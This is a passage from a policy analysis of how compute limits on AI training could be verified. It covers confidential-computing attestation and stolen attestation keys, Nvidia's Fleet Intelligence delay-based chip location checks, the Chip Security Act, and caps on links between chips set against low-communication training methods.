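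The signatures also do not show what the code does, so a file with a valid signature may contain a forbidden computation disguised as a permitted one. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of establishing what the code does, and where the model and data are, even if the owner has deliberately obscured them.

Giving the auditor full logs would reveal everything a state wants to protect, so Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to automate the check. Developers could write their programs through an interface that blocks forbidden work. Checking software could instead scan the code and usage data to infer what kind of work it is, or test a specific claim by the developer, such as a limit on the model's size. If the work passes, the session key signs a certificate, which is all the auditor sees. Both sides would have to agree on the checking software beforehand, and its hash in the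 attestation would show that the machine had loaded the agreed version.

The number of operations a chip performs is hard to get this way. O'Gara and colleagues propose that chips sign measurements of their own activity, so that a regulator can add up the computing that went into a model. But Nvidia disables the accelerator's performance counters in full confidential mode, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. A verifier would have to estimate the number of operations from the logged code or the running time.

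### Hours without a report

An attestation covers only the session that produced it, and the owner can run the next session in ordinary mode without producing one. This hardly matters in commercial use, because the customer withholds its decryption key until the attestation succeeds. But a state training its own model already has the code and the data, and needs nothing from the verifier. Confidential computing's commercial success is therefore poor evidence that it would work in a treaty.

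The verifier has to ask for an account of every hour on every declared chip. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task from checking the declared work. A third task is to find undeclared data centres.

Take a data centre with 1,000 accelerators. In 30 days they have 1,000 × 30 × 24 = 720,000 chip-hours available. If the owner presents attested records for 690,000, then 30,000 are missing, or about 4%. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the missing hours could hold

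$$30{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. That is about 1/230 of the EU threshold of 10^25, so a gap of this size in one data centre of 1,000 chips is not alarming. In a fleet of a million chips, the same 4% could hold 4.3 × 10^25 operations, more than four times the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 run took about 2.75 million chip-hours, which is only 0.4% of what a million chips have available in a month. To rule out a hidden run of that size within the month, the owner would have to account for more than 99.6% of the hours.

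Honest owners would find that difficult. The 30,000 missing hours could come from 42 chips that were broken all month, or from each chip being idle, restarting or under maintenance for one hour a day. Failures add to the missing hours. Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions. If each had taken the whole cluster out of its attested sessions for ten minutes, the interruptions alone would have removed 78 of the run's 1,296 hours, or 6%.

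The owner could also overstate the attested hours. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a single event at start-up, so the report does not show how long the session lasted. An owner could pass the check, end the session a few minutes later and claim it ran all day. To count hours, the verifier would have to repeat the challenge. The hardware destroys the session's encryption keys when someone resets the accelerator or closes the virtual machine, so if the accelerator can still answer through the same encrypted session an hour later, nobody has reset it since the last check to do other work.

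Some honest explanations are easy to check. Inspectors can look at a broken chip, or seal it until it is repaired. They can check claims of idle time against electricity use. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 30,000 hours of full work would consume about 21 megawatt-hours, against roughly 500 for all the data centre's accelerators over the month. That difference might be lost in ordinary variation on a meter for the entire building, but meters on each rack, read for the hours in question, should show it clearly. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. Inspectors don't need that distinction here, because any heavy work during a supposedly idle hour needs an explanation.

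### Stolen attestation keys

In 2025 researchers used physical access and cheap equipment to undermine attestation on current Intel and AMD server processors. Most notably, *TEE.fail* extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines, with equipment that cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). SecurityWeek reported that such keys could also compromise the attestation of Nvidia's accelerators, which depends on the host processor's report.

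Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reported that neither intended to issue mitigations. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum, both companies consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their protections, and Intel cannot fix the weakness with an update. Similarly, Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" among the threats that Nvidia's mode addresses but exclude "sophisticated" ones.

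The makers' position is reasonable for cloud computing, because a cloud company guards its buildings and would lose its customers if its staff were caught opening their servers. Under a treaty, however, the verifier's main suspect is the party that guards the building, and a state can easily afford the necessary equipment, which costs less than $1,000.

Extracting a server's attestation key does more damage than reading its memory, which reveals only what that server was doing. Someone with the key can use any machine to sign reports about work that never took place, for as long as verifiers accept the key. Checking the signatures won't expose these reports, because the signatures are mathematically genuine. A state can also extract the key years before the agreement, or from a server that it bought for the purpose and never declared.

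If the verifier accepts a report signed with any genuine key, a state may need only one stolen key to fake reports for a whole data centre. The verifier can prevent this by recording each server's key and rejecting reports from that server signed with any other. To fake the records of 2,048 accelerators in eight-accelerator servers, the state would then have to extract keys from 256 particular servers. This would take more work and leave more traces, but a state could still do it.

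### Replies to a stolen key

The usual remedy is revocation, in which the maker publishes a list of compromised keys and verifiers reject reports signed with them. This works only if someone discovers the theft, and a state that wants to cheat covertly will not announce it. If the weakness affects a whole type of processor, the maker could revoke every key of that type, but honest owners would then be unable to attest until they had new processors. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure AI chips may have to be replaced. Replacing only the host processors would be much cheaper, since they sit in sockets in most AMD and Intel servers. Inspectors could bring new processors and record their keys on installation. If these had the same weakness, though, they would be safe only behind a seal.

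Tamper-evident seals on the servers are more promising, because extracting a key requires physical access to the inside of the server. But the seals must be in place before a key is stolen, and owners have already had unsupervised access to today's servers for years. Inspectors must also check enough seals to be likely to find a broken one. If the state has opened only 256 servers in a fleet of a million accelerators, that means checking well over a thousand. Attestation then depends partly on the quality of the seals.

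Sensors provide evidence that does not depend on the stolen key. Petrie and Aarne consider power use difficult to falsify without physical modifications, and they recommend combining several independent measurements so that a cheater has to falsify all of them. Power meters work well when the owner falsely claims that the chips were idle, but they are much weaker against forged reports of what the chips were doing. A forbidden training run may use about the same amount of power as the permitted run of the same size that the owner declared. To tell them apart, a verifier would have to rerun samples of the declared work on trusted computers of its own.

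Other evidence comes from people. Petrie and Aarne suggest that national intelligence agencies could look for efforts to defeat the checks, and Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes and interviews. These methods do not depend on the hardware, but a state that can keep a small team loyal may still hide such efforts.

When the state owns the building, registered keys under well-inspected seals are the best of these defences, and revocation is the weakest. Petrie and Aarne conclude that this kind of attestation is probably not secure against sophisticated parties with unrestricted physical access, but that it could be used in international agreements while engineers develop more trusted hardware. Ansari says it needs research before governments can rely on it. He argues that the aim should be evidence of tampering, as with the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on nuclear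 material, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic.

Attestation does not help if a state openly breaks the agreement. If the state expels the inspectors, the reports stop but the accelerators keep running at full speed, and the verifier learns only that the agreement has ended, which it would have known anyway.

### Domestic regulation

The same tool is much more effective when a government uses it to regulate companies. Petrie and Aarne think its limited security may be enough for this, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to attack the verification system. The attack would require specialists and access to many servers, and employees could report it to the authorities. The regulator can also search the premises, demand billing records and prosecute, none of which it can do to a foreign state.

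Developers often don't own the machines they use. A developer that rents accelerators from a cloud company cannot open the servers and would need the cloud company's help to extract a key. The cloud company would risk its business for one customer by helping. It also knows how many chip-hours it sold to each developer, so the regulator can compare the bills with the attested hours and ask about any difference.

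This advantage shrinks for developers that own their data centres, as some of the largest do. It disappears if the government itself wants the forbidden model, because the regulator then has no reason to check for it.

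## Checking where a chip is: Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

An attestation identifies a chip but does not show where it is. Export controls depend on location, because chips can reach banned buyers after a legal sale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China.

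Fleet Intelligence is a free Nvidia service that monitors accelerators through software on the servers that hold them. Nvidia now presents it as a defence against smuggling and says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators.

### From optional tool to requirement

In December 2025 the Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could estimate a chip's location. Customers could choose whether to install it. It would use the chip's confidential-computing functions and time the messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell generation first and was studying how to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. Nvidia's public statement, however, described a tool for monitoring the health and inventory of a fleet. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in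 but, Infobae reports, did not say whether it would help against smuggling. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought it would be a poor defence because operators could decline to take part.

The service became generally available in May 2026. The operator installs an agent, a small program that reads the state of the server without changing it and sends the readings to Nvidia's cloud. The readings include power use, temperature, errors and how busy each accelerator is. Every day, or on request, the service also checks an attestation, which is a signed proof of each accelerator's firmware and configuration. Nvidia supports the agent on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so owners of H100s, which are Hopper chips, can send only the readings. This is a limit of the service, since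 H100s can attest in confidential mode and, according to Transformer, researchers have demonstrated location checks on them.

It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence establishes a location. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, operators create "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, and assign machines to them by hand. New machines start unassigned. Neither the guide nor Nvidia's launch post mentions signal delay, but CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which relays a report by The Register, lists network delay among the readings and says that a certificate built into the chip signs them all. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during audits. Auditors may therefore get a measurement, or only what the operator typed in.

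In November 2026 Nvidia started requiring some customers to use the tool. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly have to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that gives them preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software.

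On 30 November Nvidia announced a broader requirement for some "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. When the US Commerce Department audits these companies, they must use Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they have and where the chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. It gave no starting date, and according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, the announcement included no penalties or enforcement procedure.

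Fleet Intelligence still covers only a small share of Nvidia's processors. In October an Nvidia spokesperson said tens of millions of them were in service in approved countries, so 100,000 would be less than 1% of that total.

At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", as Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reported. He also conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He traced the problem to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's new requirement applies to cloud companies, so if a later buyer takes a chip out of the cloud business, it may never appear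 in the system. If the chip was enrolled before the sale, its disappearance from the system would at least give investigators a lead.

### How delay limits distance

Satellite positioning does not work well for locating chips. The signals often fail to get through data centre walls, and an owner can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The alternative uses landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the landmark measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

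Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km. More generally, the greatest possible distance is

$$d_{max} = \frac{v\,(T - s)}{2},$$

where v is the speed of the signal, T the measured time and s the shortest time the chip could take to sign.

An owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a chip can appear farther from the landmark than it is, but not closer. The number has to be random because otherwise the owner could predict it, have the chip sign the reply early, and send that reply from a computer near the landmark.

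A fast reply can show that a chip meant to be in Malaysia is not in China. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan and about 2,000 km from the mainland. If the chip replies over fibre to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 18 milliseconds, it is within 1,800 km of the landmark and cannot be in either place. A reply after 40 milliseconds proves very little, because the chip could be in China, or in Malaysia behind a busy network or an indirect cable route. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the shortest time, since one fast reply is enough. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area further, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

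A state that owns chips could use its own radio links to reply from beyond the fibre limit, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. To be safe, the verifier would use this higher speed, which makes the limit for a 10-millisecond reply 1,500 km. With such an owner, the verifier also has to avoid overestimating s. If it subtracts five milliseconds for signing and the chip needs only one, a chip connected by fibre could be 400 km farther away than the verifier calculates. Subtracting nothing avoids this mistake but makes the estimate less precise.

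The method also assumes that each chip has its own private key and that nobody can copy it. Otherwise a small computer with a copied key could answer from the approved site while the accelerator worked elsewhere. Researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD host processors in 2025, but that attack should not defeat a check that relies only on the accelerator's own key.

A secure version also needs the landmark to measure the delay. If the agent on the owner's server measured it and passed the number to the chip to sign, the owner could change the number before the chip signed it, and the signature would still be genuine. Nvidia has not published enough to show whether the landmark or the agent does the timing in Fleet Intelligence.

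The method's low precision is usually acceptable for export controls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges delay-based location much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify, and estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The landmark servers could cost more. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The H100 demonstration used rented Google servers, so a verifier may not need many new ones. Even the highest figure is small compared with the $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that secretly reached China in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation.

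### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that shows whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

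The committee's text gives the department a year after enactment, while the original bill gave it 180 days. It lets the department choose the mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean random. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment out or bring missing chips back. Rehman says she has no legal training, but her objection is sound and applies equally to a treaty.

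The text covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so an accelerator already installed abroad would apparently come under the law only if it moved or changed hands again. Nvidia can still require existing customers to install the agent, but the law would affect future shipments more than chips already in place.

The chip industry has opposed the bill. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility first. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, objects to the demand that developers validate the technology at global scale before any law requires it, because companies might not deploy it at that scale without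 a requirement.

In November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's own view. He said the company's representatives had responded to technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm the conversation. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced a tool that reports chips' locations, which makes Foster's account easier to believe, although a smuggler might be able to fool the tool.

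By 4 December the Act was close to becoming law. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares methods of locating chips by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. CSET recommends using timed signals, which it calls pings, and following up leads with physical inspections. Pings cost less than inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows. CSET expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that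 the system's "significant shortcomings" have had too little attention. It also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

### When the owner is a state

A smuggler has to hide a chip's true location, but under a treaty most of a state's accelerators would legally be on its own territory. The verifier would want to know whether they had left the buildings where the state declared them. Knowing only that a chip is within 1,000 km of a landmark would not help. To confirm over fibre that a chip is within 50 km, the landmark must receive its reply within half a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it. The landmark would have to be close to the data centre, probably on the state's territory, where it would itself need protection. Even then, the delay would not show whether the chip was in the declared building or a secret one across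 the road.

Chips that are switched off or disconnected send no reply. The cause may be a repair, a network fault, a security rule that keeps a military site offline, or the chips being moved to an undeclared building. If 1% of a fleet of a million chips were off at any time, 10,000 would not reply, almost five times the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3.

A verifier can still get something out of this. Suppose the state has moved 2,048 accelerators to a secret site, where they cannot answer in time, and they are among the 10,000 silent ones. About a fifth of the silent chips are then missing. If inspectors pick 14 of the 10,000 at random and ask to see them, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is

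$$1 - (1 - 0.2048)^{14} \approx 96\%.$$

Without the location checks, inspectors would have to pick about 1,460 chips at random from the whole fleet for a similar chance. The difference is large enough to make location checks worth having in a treaty. But this advantage depends on a complete register of the state's chips and on inspections at short notice, so that the state cannot bring a chip back before inspectors arrive. Inspectors would also have to make each chip sign a new random number in front of them, because the state could otherwise substitute a different chip.

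The calculation fails if the state leaves the chips where they are, because every accelerator in a declared building still replies correctly during a forbidden training run.

Export controls don't cover remote use either. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in a third country without importing any, and the chips will pass every location check. The Commerce Department announced a separate rule against this kind of remote access on 16 November 2026, IANS reported. Fleet Intelligence measures how busy each chip is, which might expose heavy work during supposedly idle hours. But those readings pass through a server that the owner controls, and Nvidia promised signatures only for firmware and configuration measurements in its launch post.

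The consequences of not reporting also differ between a commercial customer and a state. Nvidia can stop selling to a customer that does not cooperate. Huang told the Senate that the company had put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre firm under investigation for suspected smuggling, on a no-sale list after inspections of some shipments were blocked. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A customer that needs next year's chips has reason to avoid that list, but a state that makes its own accelerators, or already cannot buy Nvidia's best ones, has much less to lose. In an open breach, it could disconnect all its chips at once and keep computing, as it could with attestation.

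### Fears of a back door

Chinese officials worry instead that Nvidia can do too much. In 2025 China's cybersecurity regulator questioned the company about whether features for locating chips could give the United States a back door, a hidden way into secure systems. Nvidia said its chips have no back doors and no kill switch (a way to disable them remotely), and argued that both would be bad ideas. Jacobs reports that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable accelerators or change how they work.

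A location check needs neither feature. The landmark sends a number and receives a signature, and the chip's data stays where it is. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Act's 2025 draft also did not require kill switches, and it prohibited features that could disable chips without due process. But it left more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, for a later study. Foster's plan for compulsory licences gives Beijing another reason to expect demands beyond tracking.

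Even without a back door, Fleet Intelligence sends a foreign company a lot of information. Power and activity readings from a whole data centre could reveal when a large training run starts, how long it lasts and how many chips it uses. Monitoring software can also expose information to people the owner never meant to share it with. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 restricted Nvidia B300 chips on the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, using a different Nvidia monitoring tool that operators sometimes leave open to outsiders. Lava could not establish exactly where the chips were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The discovery helped export-control enforcers, but Chinese security officials would fear this kind of exposure from American monitoring software.

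Having Nvidia run the servers and judge the evidence makes sense for export control, because the United States sets the conditions of sale and a buyer who dislikes them can refuse the chips. Transformer notes that buyers who distrust tracked chips may turn to Huawei, which is a commercial risk. For a treaty, however, the arrangement is as one-sided as firmware licences, because it gives the buyer no way to check American chips in return. Fleet Intelligence also does not cover Huawei's chips.

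Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so an owner can see what the program collects. This may reassure the owner, but it does little for the verifier, because a state could run an altered copy. The verifier has to rely on the chip's signature and the landmark's clock. The published code also does not cover the accelerator's firmware, where a back door would be harder to find.

Shared control could remove some of the distrust. Each side could run its own landmarks, or a joint body could run them for both, and anyone with the public keys could check the signatures without asking Nvidia. The third party that CSET recommends would not be neutral enough, because the Commerce Department would certify it. A treaty version could also leave out the power and activity readings. The owner could then filter the connection so that only random numbers go in and only signatures come out.

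Running the landmarks jointly would not resolve the distrust over keys, because Nvidia and Huawei would still control the keys in their own chips, and either company could have kept copies.

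## Limits on the links between chips: the H800 and after

Firmware licences and location checks depend on keys that the chipmakers control. Limiting the links between chips can avoid this dependence, because an inspector can unplug a network cable from a Huawei machine as easily as from an Nvidia one. With slow enough links, accelerators could still work separately but could not efficiently exchange the intermediate results that a large training run needs. The United States has tried a mild version of this limit in its export rules.

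### The A800 and H800

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced chips to China through a rule titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered powerful chips that could exchange 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more with other chips, counting both directions and excluding transfers to and from memory, according to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022). Nvidia's A100 was exactly at this limit and its H100 was well above it, so Nvidia built versions of both with slower links for China.

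| Chip | Fast links, both directions | Chinese version | Fast links, both directions | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | A800 | 400 GB/s | 33% |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | H800 | 400 GB/s | 56% |

The H800 was also worse at the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use in simulations, but AI training hardly needs that.

Nvidia made these cuts before it sold the chips, as it did with the mining limit on its gaming cards, so neither was a retrofit.

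The United States dropped link speed as a criterion after a year. Its October 2023 rules instead used performance density, a chip's computing performance relative to its area, as the legal publisher Mondaq reported. The rules also ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*.

### DeepSeek-V3 on slower links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours: 2.664 million for the main training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer documents, and 5,000 for the final tuning. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $5.6 million, excluding all earlier research and experiments.

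V3 has 671 billion parameters, most of them in sub-networks called experts, but uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or part of one). The experts sit on different chips, so data has to travel to them and back for every token. Without countermeasures, this communication would have taken about as long as the computing. DeepSeek economised in several ways:

- It allowed each token to visit experts on at most four servers. The data crossed the slower network once for each server, and the fast links inside the server then passed it on to the right chips.
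- It scheduled the work so that the chips computed on one batch of data while another batch was travelling.
- It sent data to the experts in an 8-bit format, which halved the volume compared with 16 bits.
- It avoided splitting single multiplications across several chips, a technique that needs very fast links.

According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek also gave each server eight fast network cards to make up for the slower links between its chips. These workarounds left less of each chip for the model's arithmetic, because up to 20 of its 132 processing blocks handled communication during training.

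The total loss from the slower links is hard to measure. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million chip-hours with 30.84 million H100-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. Most of the difference comes from the design of the models. Zhao and colleagues put the training computation at 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15.6 trillion, so each H800 did about 3.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second and each H100 about 3.4 × 10^14. This comparison favors the H800, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in the 8-bit format, which can run up to twice as fast. Even so, the slower links evidently did not severely reduce the H800's performance.

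A moderate cap on the fast links therefore did not stop a skilled team from training a strong model. The number of chips may have been a tighter constraint. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that policy and regulatory constraints kept it to just over 2,000. DeepSeek's chief executive has also said that the company's problem is bans on advanced chips rather than money.

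V3 is not evidence of what a severe cap would do, because each of its chips could still send about 50 GB/s to other servers. Scher and Thiergart suggest, as an illustration, allowing 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second in each direction for a whole group of 128 chips. Just one of DeepSeek's network cards has 400,000 times that capacity. Halving the data, or sending it while the chips compute, would make little difference under such a cap.

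### Capping machines already in use

The simplest method is for inspectors to unplug cables or remove network cards and switches. In an eight-chip server the fast links run through the circuit board, so unplugging cables still leaves chips connected in groups of at least eight. The owner could also plug everything back in, though cameras would show this happening. If each cable takes a minute, ten technicians could reconnect 2,048 accelerators in under four hours, and a hundred could reconnect a million in about a week of round-the-clock work. Taking the removed parts away would help only if the state had no spares.

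Scher and Thiergart prefer special network equipment with a physical switch that allows either 1 megabit or 400 gigabits a second. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch's position without seeing the owner's code, model or data. They expect the equipment could be ready in less than two years.

A speed limit in the firmware of existing network equipment would avoid the rewiring. If the limit is an ordinary setting, though, the owner's administrators can change it remotely in seconds, and a camera would not detect the change. A limit in signed firmware is stronger, since only the maker can issue a release without it, but the owner could replace the whole device with another make. O'Gara and colleagues point out that network cards and switches can identify only the devices they are directly connected to, so they cannot determine the size of the whole cluster. Management software can monitor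 more of the cluster, but an owner might find it easy to tamper with.

Limits can also go into the accelerators themselves. In 2024 RAND's Kulp and colleagues proposed "fixed sets" of chips that communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything else. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version in which each chip would accept only approved members of its group and disable itself if it detected an unauthorised change. Replacing a broken chip would require a secure way to add the new one to the list of members, and nobody has settled how to do that. On chips already in use, fixed sets would depend on the maker's firmware, as a licence does.

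The boundaries between fixed groups also need protection. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry training results between groups. If 2,048 accelerators are split into 16 groups of 128, a state might have to compromise only one device in each group, or 16 in all, whereas it would have to compromise all 2,048 to escape an operating licence.

Encryption allows a more flexible limit. Each chip encrypts what it sends, and whoever issues the keys decides which other chips can read it. A regulator could then raise or lower the permitted size of a group of chips, an arrangement that O'Gara and colleagues call an adjustable cap. The H100 has dedicated hardware to encrypt traffic to its host processor, but not traffic on its fast links. A less secure fallback for these links would be to make chips prove their identity at random moments. Blackwell chips can encrypt their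 fast links, and an added processor at the network card could encrypt traffic between servers.

| Method | Who could reverse it | How quickly | How visibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing cables, cards or switches | The owner | Hours to days | Clear to cameras and inspectors |
| Speed limit as an ordinary setting | The owner | Seconds | Not visible on camera |
| Speed limit in signed firmware | The maker, or the owner by replacing the device | One update, or days for replacements | Only the replacement is visible |
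| Fixed groups in chip firmware | The maker | One update and a restart | Attestation might show the new firmware |
| Encryption keys | The key issuer or the maker | Minutes for new keys, a restart for new firmware | Not visible on camera |

Physical attacks on the chips might also defeat the fixed groups and the encryption keys.

A limit that depends on cables or ordinary settings would last days at most after an open breach. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this weakness and compare it to how easily the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. A limit based on expiring keys would last longer, as expiring licences would, but it again requires trust in the maker's firmware.

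A covert cheater would leave the visible cables alone and add a hidden connection. Scher and Thiergart note that even 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a group to join a distributed training run. They suggest putting each group inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The speed a hidden link needs depends on the least communication that training can work with.

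### Training with little communication

In data parallelism, the usual way of dividing a training run, each participant (one chip or a group of chips) has a full copy of the model. At every step, each participant processes its own share of the data and calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections, one for each parameter. The participants average their gradients and apply the result, so all the copies stay identical.

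Each participant must therefore send one full set of numbers and receive another. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, that makes

$$2 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 280\ \text{GB}$$

per step. If the link carries 50 GB/s, counting both directions together, the exchange takes 5.6 seconds. At 0.1 GB/s it takes 2,800 seconds, or about 47 minutes, and a run of many thousands of steps becomes hopeless.

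Participants can escape this by exchanging results less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each one trains its copy alone for many steps, and they then average the changes they have made. If they do this every 500 steps, the 47 minutes come to 5.6 seconds a step, the same as with a link 500 times faster. They can also compress the changes before sending them. The average communication time per step is then

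$$t = \frac{2Pb}{B\,H\,c},$$

where P is the number of parameters, b the bytes for each, B the speed of the link in both directions together, H the number of steps between exchanges and c the compression factor.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less effective. Scher and Thiergart reviewed the experiments published by late 2024. With a model of 150 million parameters, exchanging every 500 steps worked about as well as ordinary training. With 1.1 billion parameters, exchanging every 125 steps worked slightly worse than ordinary training with the same total computation, and exchanging every 500 steps worked worse still. A separate method compressed gradients 117-fold without harm, but only for fine-tuning, which adjusts a model that is already trained.

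Much larger runs have followed. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines across three continents, and reported that the machines spent 83% to 96% of their time computing. Covenant-72B, released in 2026, has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Its developers combined infrequent exchanges with heavy compression, and report results competitive with those of conventionally trained models that used similar amounts of computing. At about six operations per parameter per token, its training took roughly 5 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the EU threshold of 10^25. Low-communication training has therefore produced models of useful size, but these runs used less computing than an agreement would probably forbid.

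Ordinary internet connections are also much faster than 1 megabit a second. Scher and Thiergart chose that figure to account for training methods that need little communication. They assume a developer could exchange results 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold. A model the size of Llama 405B would then need about 13 megabytes (about 100 megabits) a second in each direction for every group of 128 chips, roughly a hundred times what the cap allows.

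A smaller model would suffer much less. For 70 billion parameters, with an exchange every 500 steps and 100-fold compression, the formula gives

$$t = \frac{280 \times 10^9}{250{,}000 \times 500 \times 100} \approx 22\ \text{seconds}$$

per step under the same cap. If each step contains about six seconds of computing, as in the Llama run that Scher and Thiergart use, training takes roughly four times as long as it would with unlimited links. A state might accept that. It is uncertain whether 500 steps and 100-fold compression would work together at this size, but a verifier could not safely assume that they wouldn't.

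The cap is more effective against another way of dividing the work, pipeline parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a few layers of the model and passes its results to the next. Scher and Thiergart calculate that at 1 megabit a second, only 12.5 tokens a second could pass through such a pipeline. Even if compression and other techniques improved this a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

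Scher and Thiergart doubted that better methods would ever let training need as little communication between chips as serving text does, but they expected to have to revise the limits as methods improved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their work, published in March 2026, still lists distributed training among the core challenges for verification.

### Serving models under a cap

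An agreement would probably let owners keep running existing models to answer users' requests. This needs little bandwidth because text takes up very little space. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of 128 chips running Llama 405B for users would read at most about 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, this is 85 kilobytes a second, which is below their cap of 125 kilobytes a second. Ordinary training of the same model would need 131 gigabytes a second in each direction, about 1.5 million times more.

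More efficient serving narrows this gap. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports how DeepSeek serves its models on H800s. Groups of 32 chips process users' requests, and groups of 144 generate the answers. Each chip processing requests handles 4,026 new tokens a second. At that speed, 128 chips would need about 9 megabits a second for incoming text alone. Scher and Thiergart think text can probably be compressed to less than one bit per token, which could bring this back under 1 megabit a second.

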